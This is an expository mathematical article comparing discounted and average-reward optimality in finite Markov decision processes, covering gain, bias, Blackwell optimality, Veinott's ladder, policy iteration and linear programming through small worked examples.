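# Average-optimal policies and the limit of discounted optimality

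## Markov decision processes, discounted reward and average reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Since the process may run forever, comparing two ways of acting requires a rule that turns an endless stream of rewards into one number. Two rules are standard. Discounted reward multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Average reward is the long-run mean reward per step, with no discount for delay.

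The discounted and average reward criteria can disagree about which policy is best, though one would expect less disagreement as the discount factor approaches one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, state the known result for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one also maximises average reward, but a policy that maximises average reward may remain suboptimal however close the discount factor gets to one. This relationship matters in practice because efficient general algorithms exist for discounted problems, and many methods for the average-reward problem work by solving a discounted one with a factor close to one.

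Howard (1960) studied average reward to avoid total rewards that grow without limit. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, needed both criteria because some of their theorems on power-seeking cover every discount factor and others cover only average reward.

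### The model

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. Turner and colleagues call these three components a "rewardless MDP". They add the reward function R separately, as one number R(s) for each state s, so that they can vary the agent's objective while holding the environment fixed. Grand-Clément and Petrik let the reward depend on the action too, which includes state-only rewards as a special case.

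Howard (2002) recalled an early commercial application, his work on catalogue mailing for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and the reward was the marginal profit from a transition less the cost of the catalogues mailed. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, found the optimum under both the discounted and the average criterion. The best mailing rule balanced immediate return against the effect on later transitions, and so differed from the rule with the highest immediate return. The model predicted a rise in profitability of a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year.

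A policy is a deterministic rule that assigns one action to each state and does not change over time. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) also defines policies that randomise or that depend on the whole history of the process. In a finite MDP, under either criterion, some policy of the simpler kind does at least as well as every randomised or history-dependent one. There are also only finitely many of these simpler policies. With ten states and two actions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so an argument about what happens as the discount factor approaches one has to deal with only that many cases.

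### Three routes from Start

An environment with five states can show the two criteria agreeing and disagreeing. The agent begins in Start (reward 0), the only state with a choice of actions. The first action leads to Prize (reward 3) and then to Empty (reward 0), where the process stays for ever. The second leads to Wait (reward 0) and then to Home (reward 1), where the process stays for ever. The third leads straight to Home. All transitions are deterministic, so there are three policies, one for each route.

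The Prize route collects a total reward of 3, and the other two routes each collect an infinite total, so total reward cannot distinguish going straight Home from spending time in Wait first. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, present the average and discounted criteria as two responses to this problem.

### Discounted value

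The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discounted value of a policy π from state s is

V(π, s, γ) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the process passes through under π, and E is the expected value over the chance in the transitions. The sum is always finite: if no reward exceeds M in size, the value cannot exceed M/(1−γ). With γ = 0.95, in Puterman and Chan's illustration, a decision maker is indifferent between one unit of reward next period and 0.95 units now.

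The Prize route gives a reward of 3 after one step, so its value from Start is 3γ. The direct route gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first onwards, so its value is γ/(1−γ). The route through Wait gives the same rewards as the direct route one step later, so its value is γ²/(1−γ).

As γ approaches one, the values of the two Home routes grow without bound. Multiplying them by (1−γ) gives the normalised value, (1−γ)V(π, s, γ), which stays bounded. Puterman and Chan show that discounting is equivalent to counting undiscounted reward in a process that stops with probability 1−γ at each step, whatever the agent does. Such a process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average: 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Normalised value is therefore expected total reward divided by expected lifetime, so a single prize of 3 counts for much less when the expected lifetime is 100 steps than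 when it is 2.

### Gain

The gain of a policy from a state is its long-run average reward per step:

g(π, s) = lim (1/N) · E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_{N−1})], as N grows without limit.

Over the first N steps (N ≥ 2), the Prize route averages 3/N, the route through Wait averages (N−2)/N, and the direct route averages (N−1)/N. The gains are the limits of these averages as N grows, which are 0, 1 and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average return does not depend on anything gathered in finite time, so neither the prize of 3 nor the step lost in Wait affects the gain. Both Home policies have the highest gain available from every state, so both are average-optimal.

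The limit in this definition does not exist for some policies. Suppose an agent can choose between reward 0 and reward 1 at each step, and collects them in alternating runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The agent needs some record of the past to behave like this, but Puterman and Chan note that the limit always exists when the state set is finite and the policy is stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step.

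The choice between discounted and average reward depends on what the rewards are. Puterman and Chan give money as the standard example for discounting, since inflation makes early income preferable to late income. Their example for average reward is a queue in which the decision maker checks the state every second and sets the speed of service. The average suits this queue because there is no reason to value later seconds less than earlier ones.

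The table sets the three routes side by side.

| Route from Start | Rewards, step by step | Discounted value | Normalised value | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, then Empty | 0, 3, 0, 0, … | 3γ | 3γ(1−γ) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.0297 | 0 |
| Wait, then Home | 0, 0, 1, 1, … | γ²/(1−γ) | γ² | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| Straight to Home | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | γ/(1−γ) | γ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

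The Prize route is the best of the three at γ = 0.5 but the worst by a wide margin at γ = 0.9. In each row, the normalised value approaches the gain as γ increases. The values at γ = 0.99 are also very close to the plain averages over the first 100 steps, which are 0.03, 0.98 and 0.99.

### Why normalised value tends to the gain

The convergence in the table holds for any fixed policy in any finite MDP. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the expected rewards at successive steps, the normalised value is their weighted average, with weights (1−γ)γᵗ that sum to one. The first two steps carry three quarters of the weight at γ = 0.5, but only about 2 per cent at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches one, the total weight on any fixed number of initial steps approaches zero, and the average spreads over an ever longer future.

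A rearrangement turns this into a proof. Let aₙ be the plain average of the first n expected rewards. Then

(1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = (1−γ)²(a₁ + 2γa₂ + 3γ²a₃ + …).

The left side is the normalised value. On the right, the weights (1−γ)², 2γ(1−γ)², 3γ²(1−γ)² and so on again sum to one, and each shrinks to zero as γ approaches one. The averages aₙ converge to the gain by definition. So for γ close to one, nearly all the weight lies on averages close to the gain, and the normalised value converges to it.

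Dewanto and Gallagher reach the same limit through an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

V(π, s, γ) = g(π, s)/(1−γ) + bias + an error that vanishes as γ approaches one.

The bias is the total reward a policy collects above or below its gain before it settles down. Multiplying the expansion by (1−γ) and letting γ approach 1 leaves only the gain. For the direct route, the expansion has no error term, since its discounted value is γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1. The gain is 1, and the bias is −1 because the agent misses one unit of reward by spending the first step in Start.

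If a policy cycles, its expected reward at step t may never converge. Dewanto and Gallagher assume throughout that such cycles do not occur. The argument from averages works without this assumption because it uses only the convergence of the aₙ. For example, suppose a policy alternates between two states X and Y, starting in X, with reward 0 in X and 2 in Y. The rewards run 0, 2, 0, 2, …, and their running average tends to 1. The discounted value is 2γ/(1−γ²), so the normalised value is 2γ/(1+γ). This is 0.667 at γ = 0.5, 0.947 at γ = 0.9 and 0.995 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 1, the average reward, as γ → 1.

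Turner and colleagues analyze the same kind of two-state loop by counting visits, without fixing any rewards. The visit distribution of a policy from a given start is the discounted expected count of visits to each state. For the loop starting from X, it is 1/(1−γ²) for X and γ/(1−γ²) for Y. Multiplied by (1−γ), these counts become 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), which both tend to one half as γ approaches 1. This limit is the policy's recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time it spends in each state. The gain is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share. Because the visit counts depend only on the environment and the policy, the same calculation works for every reward function.

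In the three-route example, visit counts also show what is lost in the limit. The direct route and the route through Wait have the same RSD, with all of the time in Home, and therefore the same gain under any reward function. Their visit distributions differ, because the direct route makes γ/(1−γ) discounted visits to Home and the slower one makes γ²/(1−γ), which is γ fewer. With a reward of 1 in Home, the direct route's discounted value is therefore higher by γ, and this lead approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. In normalised value the lead is γ(1−γ), which falls from 0.25 at γ = 0.5 to 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 and vanishes in the limit. An agent with any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 strictly prefers the direct route, while an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between the two.

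## Finding the average-optimal policies for a reward function

Average reward often leaves several policies tied for first place, as it does for the two routes to Home, so a complete solution of an average-reward problem is a set of policies. Turner and colleagues build this set from the long-run outcomes that are available from each state. Their Definition 6.10 is

RSD(s) = { lim (1−γ) f(π, s, γ) as γ → 1 : π is a policy },

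where f(π, s, γ) is the visit distribution of π from state s.

In the small environment that Turner and colleagues use as a case study, six RSDs are available from the start. Four put all the time in one state, and two divide it equally between a pair of states. In one pair, the agent could also stay permanently in either state, and staying in the better one always gives at least as much average reward as alternating. Alternating can therefore tie for the best RSD but can never be the only best one, so it is not in RSD_nd(s), the set of RSDs that are strictly best under at least one reward function. In the other pair, the agent can stay in only one of the states, so alternating is strictly best when the other state has the higher reward.

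Definition 6.11 then gives the average-optimal set:

Π^avg(R) = { π : for every state s, the RSD of π from s maximises Σ d(s′)R(s′) over all d in RSD(s) }.

The sum over all states s′ is the gain, so a policy belongs to the set when no other policy has a higher gain from any state.

### Optimal from every state

An average-optimal policy must have the highest possible gain from every state, so some policies that have the highest possible gain from the agent's starting state are not average-optimal. Suppose an agent in Hall can move to Garden (reward 1 forever) or to Cellar (reward 0), and an agent in Cellar can move to Garden or stay. If the agent starts in Hall, the policy that moves from Hall to Garden but stays in Cellar never reaches Cellar and has gain 1, the highest possible. But its gain from Cellar is 0 when 1 is possible, so it is not in Π^avg(R). Of the four policies in this environment,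 three have the highest possible gain from Hall, but only two are average-optimal.

In a finite MDP, the set of average-optimal policies is never empty, even though a policy must attain the best gain from every starting state to belong to it. In *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977) credit Derman with proving that some deterministic policy does this.

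The requirement also doesn't rule out any of the best long-run outcomes from a given start. If a policy has the best gain from s, we can keep its actions in the states it can reach from s and use the actions of an average-optimal policy everywhere else. The combined policy has the same RSD from s and is average-optimal. In the example, this means changing the action in Cellar, which doesn't affect an agent that starts in Hall.

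### Listing the policies

For a small MDP, we can find the average-optimal policies directly from the definition by listing every policy, computing its RSD and gain from each state, and keeping the policies that achieve the highest gain from every state.

The first step in finding a policy's RSD is to identify its recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. All other states are transient, meaning that the process eventually stops visiting them. Each recurrent class has a single long-run distribution of time over its states, which can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The RSD from a given start state is the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability of ending up in each class.

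A two-state exercise in *Policy Iteration and Linear Programming for Average Cost MDPs*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, illustrates the calculation. The exercise uses costs, so lower averages are better. From either state, action u₁ leads to state 1 with probability 3/4 and to state 2 with probability 1/4, and action u₂ reverses these probabilities. In state 1, u₁ costs 2 and u₂ costs 0.5. In state 2, u₁ costs 1 and u₂ costs 3. Always using u₁ puts the process in state 1 three quarters of the time, at an average cost of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Always using u₂ costs 2.375 on average. Using u₁ in state 1 and u₂ in state 2 averages 2.5. Using u₂ in state 1 and u₁ in state 2 averages 0.75, so this policy is the only member of the average-optimal set.

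The list of policies soon becomes too long. With 50 states, as in Howard's catalogue model, and only two actions in each, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. Examining each state separately would take only a hundred comparisons, but for average reward it can give a wrong answer.

### The loop example

Suppose states a and b each have reward 0, and the agent can move from either one to the other or to c. State c has reward 1, and the agent stays there for ever. There are four policies. In three of them, at least one of a and b leads to c, and the gain is 1 from every state. If only one leads to c, an agent starting in the other arrives one step later, which doesn't change the gain. In the fourth policy, a and b lead to each other, so an agent that starts in either state alternates between them for ever and has gain 0.

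Three of the four policies are therefore average-optimal. One of them uses the move from a to b, and another uses the move from b to a. The fourth policy uses both moves and has the lowest possible gain. So a policy can fail to be average-optimal even if each of its actions is used by some average-optimal policy.

With a discount factor below one, this way of assembling the set works. Write V*(s) for the highest discounted value available from s. A policy is discounted-optimal exactly when each of its actions attains the maximum in

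V*(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ p(s′|s, action) V*(s′),

where p(s′|s, action) is the probability of moving to s′. In the loop example, going from a to c through b loses γ in discounted value, just as going Home through Wait did. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the test at a therefore rejects the detour without any need to know what the policy does at b. Average reward attaches no cost to a single step of delay, and a test of one step at a time cannot detect that the delay never ends.

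The loop also shows that the gain can change abruptly. Suppose that at each step from a or b, the agent moves to c with a small probability ε and otherwise moves to the other of these two states. For every positive ε it eventually reaches c, so its gain is 1, but at ε = 0 the gain drops to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik cite this kind of discontinuity as a reason gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments, can be inefficient for average reward.

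### The gain and bias equations

The standard theory handles larger problems with two equations for each state. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, call them the gain equation and the bias equation. With rewards that depend only on the state, they are

gain equation: G(s) = max Σ p(s′|s, action) G(s′), over all actions;

bias equation: G(s) + B(s) = R(s) + max Σ p(s′|s, action) B(s′), over the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation.

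The unknowns are G and B, where G(s) is the best gain from s. The gain equation requires an action that does not lower the agent's long-run prospects, and the bias equation is used to compare the remaining actions by how much reward they collect above or below the gain. If G and B satisfy both equations at every state, then G is the best gain, and any policy whose actions attain both maxima at every state is average-optimal. IISc's slides state the same result for costs. Only G is unique, since adding the same constant to every value of B leaves both equations satisfied, although Fearnley and Savani describe the solution as unique.

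In the loop example, G is 1 at all three states. Moving from a to either b or c therefore leads to a state with G = 1, so both actions satisfy the gain equation. The same is true at b, so the gain equation alone allows all four policies, including the loop.

With B(c) = 0, the bias equation has the solution B(a) = B(b) = −1. At a, the left side is 1 − 1 = 0. On the right side, moving to c gives 0 and moving to b gives −1, so only the move to c attains the maximum. The same calculation applies at b. Requiring both equations at every state therefore leaves only the policy that goes straight to c from both a and b. This excludes the loop, but also two policies that are average-optimal.

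Schweitzer and Federgruen prove that a policy is average-optimal if and only if its actions satisfy the gain equation at every state and the bias equation at every state that is recurrent under the policy.

| Move from a | Move from b | Gain from a and b | Gain equation | Bias equation at every state | Bias equation at recurrent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to c | to c | 1 | holds | holds | holds |
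| to c | to a | 1 | holds | fails at b | holds |
| to b | to c | 1 | holds | fails at a | holds |
| to b | to a | 0 | holds | fails at a and b | fails at a and b |

In the second and third rows, only c is recurrent, so it does not matter that the bias equation fails at a or b. In the last row, a and b are recurrent. Whether the move from a to b is acceptable depends on the action at b, because that action determines whether a is recurrent.

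A short calculation shows why the test works. Take a policy that satisfies the gain equation everywhere, and define its shortfall at s as

G(s) + B(s) − R(s) − Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) B(s′).

The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero where the action attains the maximum in the bias equation. Now average the shortfalls over the policy's long run from some start. The two B terms cancel, because B at the next state has the same long-run average as B at the present one. The average of G equals its value at the start, because under the gain equation the expected value of G does not change from step to step. What remains is

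best gain − gain of the policy = long-run average shortfall.

A shortfall at a recurrent state affects the average, but one at a transient state does not because it occurs only finitely often. In the loop, the shortfall is 1 at both a and b, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

Schweitzer and Federgruen also give a five-state example in which the best gain is 0 from every state. In one version, the only negative reward is for an action that leads from state 5 to state 2. Two of the six policies use this action. One of them then alternates between states 2 and 3 and never returns to 5, so it receives the negative reward at most once and is average-optimal. The other cycles through states 2, 4 and 5, so it receives the negative reward on every third step and is not average-optimal.

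### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration solves the two equations by repeatedly improving one policy. Each round computes the gain and bias of the current policy, then looks for states where a different action leads to a higher expected gain, and switches to it. If there are none, it looks among the actions that tie for the highest expected gain for one that improves the right side of the bias equation. It keeps the current action if it is among the best, and stops when no action in any state is an improvement. Each switch raises the gain or the bias from some state without lowering the gain anywhere, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy. It must therefore stop, because there are finitely many policies.

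In the two-state exercise on IISc's slides, the starting policy uses u₁ in state 1 and u₂ in state 2, and its average cost is 2.5. Solving the evaluation equations with the relative cost of state 1 fixed at 0 gives a relative cost of 2 for state 2. In state 1, u₁ then scores 2 + ¼ × 2 = 2.5 and u₂ scores 0.5 + ¾ × 2 = 2, so the policy switches to u₂, which has the lower cost. In state 2, u₂ scores 4.5 and u₁ scores 1.5, so the policy switches to u₁. The new policy has an average cost of 0.75, and a second round yields no further improvement.

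Fixing one relative cost is enough here because the exercise is unichain, meaning that every policy has only one recurrent class. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) explains that the evaluation equations never determine the bias completely. In a unichain problem, the solutions differ by one constant, which affects all actions equally. In a multichain problem, where some policy has several recurrent classes, the constant can differ between classes and so change which action looks best. IISc's slides add a third set of equations to fix the bias in that case.

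The loop example is multichain, since the loop policy has the recurrent classes {a, b} and {c}. Under the loop policy, moving to c instead raises the gain from 0 to 1 at both a and b. If policy iteration makes both switches, it stops at the policy that goes straight to c. The policy that goes from b to a and from a to c is already average-optimal, but policy iteration still changes it, because moving from b to c raises the bias at b from −2 to −1. Whichever policy it starts from, the algorithm can return only the policy that goes straight to c, and not the other two average-optimal policies.

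Policy iteration is also slow on some problems. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) describes average-reward MDPs on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the problem when the algorithm switches the action in every improvable state at once.

Value iteration may be needed for very large problems, and Schweitzer and Federgruen describe it as the only practical method at that scale. It computes the highest total reward available over n steps, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the actions that attain it. If the total minus n times the best gain converges as n grows, the actions chosen for large n form an average-optimal policy. Cycles can prevent convergence. For example, when a process alternates between reward 0 and reward 2, starting with 0, the difference alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Schweitzer and Federgruen cite an example by Lanery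 in which the limit does not exist and the chosen policy is not average-optimal. When value iteration works, it also returns one policy at a time.

### Linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Grand-Clément and Petrik count it as an efficient way to find an average-optimal policy, and it needs none of the structural assumptions that most recent algorithms for average reward rely on. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, gives the general form, which Denardo and Fox proposed in 1968:

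minimise Σ β(s) v(s), subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ p(s′|s, action) v(s′) and

v(s) + u(s) ≥ R(s) + Σ p(s′|s, action) u(s′), for every state and action.

The weights β(s) can be any positive numbers. If they add up to one, they can be read as the probabilities of starting in each state. The constraints are the gain and bias equations written as inequalities, and at the optimum, v(s) is the best gain from s.

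This program gives the best gain, but the policy comes from its dual, a second linear program built from the same data. The dual has two variables for each state and action. x(s, action) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in s taking that action, and y(s, action) accounts for movement through states on the way to a recurrent class. The dual maximises total reward weighted by x. The resulting policy takes an action with positive x in every state that has one, and an action with positive y in every other state.

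In 1970 Derman remarked that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of this dual for problems with several recurrent classes. The method then available needed a second linear program to find the actions in some states. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979) proved that one linear program is enough. Their rule for finding the actions applies to a corner solution, one that is not a mixture of two other solutions.

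In the loop example with β = 1/3 for each state, every optimal solution has x = 1 at c and x = 0 at a and b, so the actions at a and b depend on y. There are three corner solutions. In the first, y is 1/3 each for the moves from a to c and from b to c. In the second, y is 1/3 for b to a and 2/3 for a to c, since the flow from b now passes through a. The third swaps a and b. No corner solution has positive y on both a to b and b to a, so the program never returns the policy that loops between them. The solver can return any of the three average-optimal policies, depending on which corner it reaches.

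A simpler linear program for unichain problems leaves out y. In the loop example, it would find x = 1 at c and leave the actions at a and b arbitrary, which could produce the loop. Kallenberg gives a three-state example of the same failure. It is also hard to check in advance whether the simpler program is safe to use, because deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

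Collecting all the optimal solutions of the dual may not recover the whole average-optimal set. Kallenberg shows that solutions and policies do not correspond one to one in general, although the three corners match the three policies in the loop example. Two different solutions can give the same policy. A single corner solution can have positive x on two actions in one state, and so give two optimal policies. A solution that is not optimal for the linear program can still give an average-optimal policy.

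### Answering questions about the whole set

Listing Π^avg(R) can be impractical even with a perfect test, because the set may be huge. If we replace a and b with ten states, each of which can move to any of the other nine or to c, then a policy is average-optimal exactly when its moves contain no cycle among the ten states. By Cayley's formula for counting trees, 11⁹ = 2,357,947,691 of the 10¹⁰ policies satisfy this condition.

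We can answer many questions about the set without listing its policies. To check whether a given policy belongs to it, we can solve the linear program once for the best gain from every state and compare this with the policy's own gain. To check whether some average-optimal policy takes a particular action in a particular state, we can delete the other actions in that state and solve the program again. Such a policy exists if the best gain is unchanged from every state. In the loop example, forcing either the move from a to b or the move from b to a alone leaves all the gains at 1, but forcing both reduces the gain from a and b to 0.

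Predicting which average-optimal policy an algorithm will return is much harder. Fearnley and Savani studied a version of policy iteration that makes only the switch with the largest immediate improvement in each round. They proved that deciding whether its final policy uses a given action is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. If the policy an algorithm returns doesn't use an action, that is therefore poor evidence that no average-optimal policy uses it. Running the linear program again with that action forced is a far easier way to find out.

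## Comparing the two policy sets

Many policies with the same average reward have different discounted values when the discount factor γ is just below one. A policy is discounted-optimal at γ if it has the highest discounted value from every state. The Blackwell-optimal set, Π*(R,1), contains the policies that are discounted-optimal for every γ from some threshold up to one.

In a finite MDP this set always has at least one member. Grand-Clément and Petrik follow Puterman's textbook in explaining why. The discounted value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is some γ below one after which no two policies change order in any state, and the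 same policies remain optimal for every γ between that point and one.

In the three-route example, the optimal set contains only the Prize route when γ < 2/3, both the Prize route and the direct route when γ = 2/3, and only the direct route when γ > 2/3. Π*(R,1) therefore contains only the direct route. A general bound by Turner and colleagues allows up to 33 different optimal sets in an environment with five states and three routes, but this example has only three.

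### Why Blackwell-optimal policies are average-optimal

Let π be a Blackwell-optimal policy and σ any other policy. For every state s and every γ close enough to one,

(1−γ)V(π, s, γ) ≥ (1−γ)V(σ, s, γ).

As γ approaches one, the left side tends to g(π, s) and the right side to g(σ, s). Limits preserve ≥, so g(π, s) ≥ g(σ, s). Since this holds for every σ and every s, π has the highest gain from every state and belongs to Π^avg(R).

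The converse fails because a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. The direct route has a higher normalised value than the route through Wait at every γ between 0 and 1, but the difference goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. The route through Wait is therefore average-optimal but not discounted-optimal at any γ between 0 and 1. Π^avg(R) contains both routes to Home, while Π*(R,1) contains only the direct route.

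The same thing happens whenever we choose from a finite list of options whose scores vary continuously with some parameter. If one option is strictly better than another at the limit, it is already better just before the limit. Suppose σ has a gain 0.2 higher than π's from some state. Once each policy's normalised value from that state is within 0.05 of its gain, σ's value is still at least 0.1 higher, so π cannot be discounted-optimal. But if two options tie at the limit, either may be better at every parameter value close to it. Options that remain best as the parameter approaches the limit are therefore also best at the limit, but they may not be the only ones.

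In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, all three policies are average-optimal but only one is Blackwell-optimal, which is the largest difference possible with three policies. An agent chooses once among three routes, with discounted returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². All three routes end in a state that gives reward 0 forever, so every policy has gain 0 and is average-optimal. Only the first is Blackwell-optimal. The third has the same return as the first at γ = 3/4 and a lower return at every other γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe the third policy as neither Blackwell-optimal nor average-optimal, but "nor average-optimal" appears to be a slip, since all three policies tie under their own definition of average reward.

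### Discounted value near γ = 1

To see what breaks a tie in gain, we need further terms of the expansion of discounted value into gain and bias. They follow from the fact that discounted value is a ratio of polynomials. Normalised value is then such a ratio too, and it stays finite at γ = 1. Such a ratio has a power series in (1−γ) near that point. Dividing the series by (1−γ) gives

V(π, s, γ) = g(π, s)/(1−γ) + b(π, s) + c₁(π, s)(1−γ) + c₂(π, s)(1−γ)² + …

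The second coefficient, b, is the bias, which measures the reward collected above or below the gain. Subtracting the gain from the reward at every step gives a discounted total of V(π, s, γ) − g(π, s)/(1−γ), which tends to b(π, s).

For a policy that cycles, the undiscounted total reward relative to the gain may not converge. If the rewards alternate between 0 and 2, the gain is 1 and the running total relative to it alternates between −1 and 0. The discounted value is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1+γ), and the second term tends to −1/2 as γ → 1, so the bias is −1/2, the average of the running totals.

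For the three routes, the expansions are short enough to write in full:

- straight to Home: γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1
- through Wait: γ²/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) − 2 + (1−γ)
- Prize: 3γ = 3 − 3(1−γ)

| Route from Start | Gain | Bias | Coefficient of (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Home | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wait, then Home | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Prize, then Empty | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The Prize route has by far the highest bias, but bias matters only between policies with equal gain. A difference in gain is divided by (1−γ), so it outweighs any fixed difference in bias as γ approaches 1. The direct route's discounted value minus the Prize route's is 1/(1−γ) − 4 + 3(1−γ), which is −0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 96.03 at γ = 0.99. The two Home routes have equal gain, and the direct route is better because its bias is −1 and the other's is −2.

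### Veinott's ladder

Near γ = 1, comparing two policies from a given state is like comparing two words in a dictionary. The gain comes first, then the bias, then c₁, c₂ and so on, and the first coefficient that differs decides. Stopping the comparison at different points gives a ladder of optimality criteria, named here after Veinott, who worked on these nested comparisons in the 1960s. For n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, a policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every policy σ and every state s, the limit of

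[V(π, s, γ) − V(σ, s, γ)] / (1−γ)ⁿ as γ → 1

is never negative, though it may be infinite.

With n = −1, the expression is the difference in normalised value, and its limit is the difference in gain. This criterion is average optimality, also called gain optimality. With n = 0, the limit is infinite if π has the higher gain, and equals the difference in bias if the gains are equal. A policy that meets this criterion is bias-optimal: it has the highest gain from every state and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. Each further increase in n compares one more coefficient and keeps only policies that met the previous criterion. Blackwell-optimal policies meet the criterion for every n, because the difference in the numerator is never negative for them once γ is close to one. Conversely, a policy that meets every criterion is Blackwell-optimal, since any difference in value that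 persists as γ approaches one must appear in some coefficient.

The ladder can also be used to compute a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an algorithm from Veinott (1969) that solves a nested set of optimality equations, with one stage for each n from −1 to the number of states minus one. A later version by O'Sullivan and Veinott solves three linear programs at each stage, so the five-state example would need 18 linear programs. The method runs in polynomial time, but Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation in 2023.

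A policy can satisfy the gain and bias equations at every state without being bias-optimal. Suppose there are three states, One, Two and Zero, named after their rewards. In One, the agent can stay or move to Two. Two always leads to Zero, and Zero always leads back to One. Starting from One, always staying gives rewards 1, 1, 1, ..., while always moving gives 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, .... Both policies have gain 1 from every state. With B = 0 at One and Two and B = −1 at Zero, the bias equation holds at every state, and staying and moving both attain its maximum at One.

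The two policies have different biases, though. Going round from One has a discounted value γ/(1+γ+γ²) higher than staying there. This difference tends to 1/3 as γ tends to 1, so the bias at One is 1/3 for going round and 0 for staying. The bias equation does not distinguish the policies because it determines B only up to a constant, and their biases differ by 1/3 at all three states. Policy iteration that starts from staying would therefore find no improvement and stop at a policy that is average-optimal but not bias-optimal.

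This example also shows that a common explanation of bias doesn't cover every case. Solms describes the bias stage of policy iteration as choosing the best actions in transient states. That correctly describes the choice between Wait and going straight Home, but an agent that starts in One never visits a transient state under either policy. The tie in gain here concerns the order of rewards within a repeating cycle. Going round brings the 2 before the 0, which raises the discounted return at every discount factor between 0 and 1 but doesn't affect the long-run average.

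### Ties in both gain and bias

Two policies can tie on gain and bias and still differ at every discount factor. Suppose an agent can go from Start directly to Coin (reward 1) and then to End (reward 0 for ever), or can pass through Delay (reward 0) on the way to Coin. The early route is worth γ and the late route γ². Both have gain 0, since they collect nothing after Coin, and bias 1, since each collects a total of 1. The next coefficient separates them:

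γ = 1 − (1−γ), and γ² = 1 − 2(1−γ) + (1−γ)².

Both routes are bias-optimal, but only the early one is Blackwell-optimal. Its discounted value is higher by γ(1−γ), which is at most 1/4 and tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The difference vanishes because the later route only postpones a single reward. In the choice between Wait and going straight Home, the same one-step delay removed one reward from an endless stream, which lowered the discounted value by γ, and that loss tends to 1.

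No fixed n is enough for every finite MDP. Suppose one route gives rewards 1, −2 and 1 before reaching End, and another gives only zeros. The first is worth γ − 2γ² + γ³ = γ(1−γ)², which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. But its gain, bias and coefficient of (1−γ) are all 0, as they are for the route of zeros, so the routes tie up to n = 1 and first differ at n = 2. With rewards of 1, −3, 3 and −1, the first route is worth γ(1−γ)³, and the routes first differ at n = 3. Longer sequences of this kind can make the first difference appear at any larger n, but they need more states.

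### Average optimality in terms of discounting

Average optimality has an exact description in terms of discounted value, although an average-optimal policy may never be discounted-optimal. Write V*(s, γ) for the highest discounted value from s. A policy π is average-optimal if and only if, for every ε > 0, there is a γ₀ below one such that

(1−γ)V(π, s, γ) ≥ (1−γ)V*(s, γ) − ε for every state s and every γ from γ₀ up to one.

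In words, the policy comes as close as we like to the best normalised value, provided γ is close enough to one.

The proof needs only the limits already established. The best normalised value from s is the largest among finitely many policies. Each policy's normalised value tends to its gain, so the largest tends to the best gain from s. If π is average-optimal, its normalised value has the same limit, so the gap between the best normalised value and π's vanishes. Conversely, if the gap vanishes from every state, π's gain equals the best gain from every state, so π is average-optimal.

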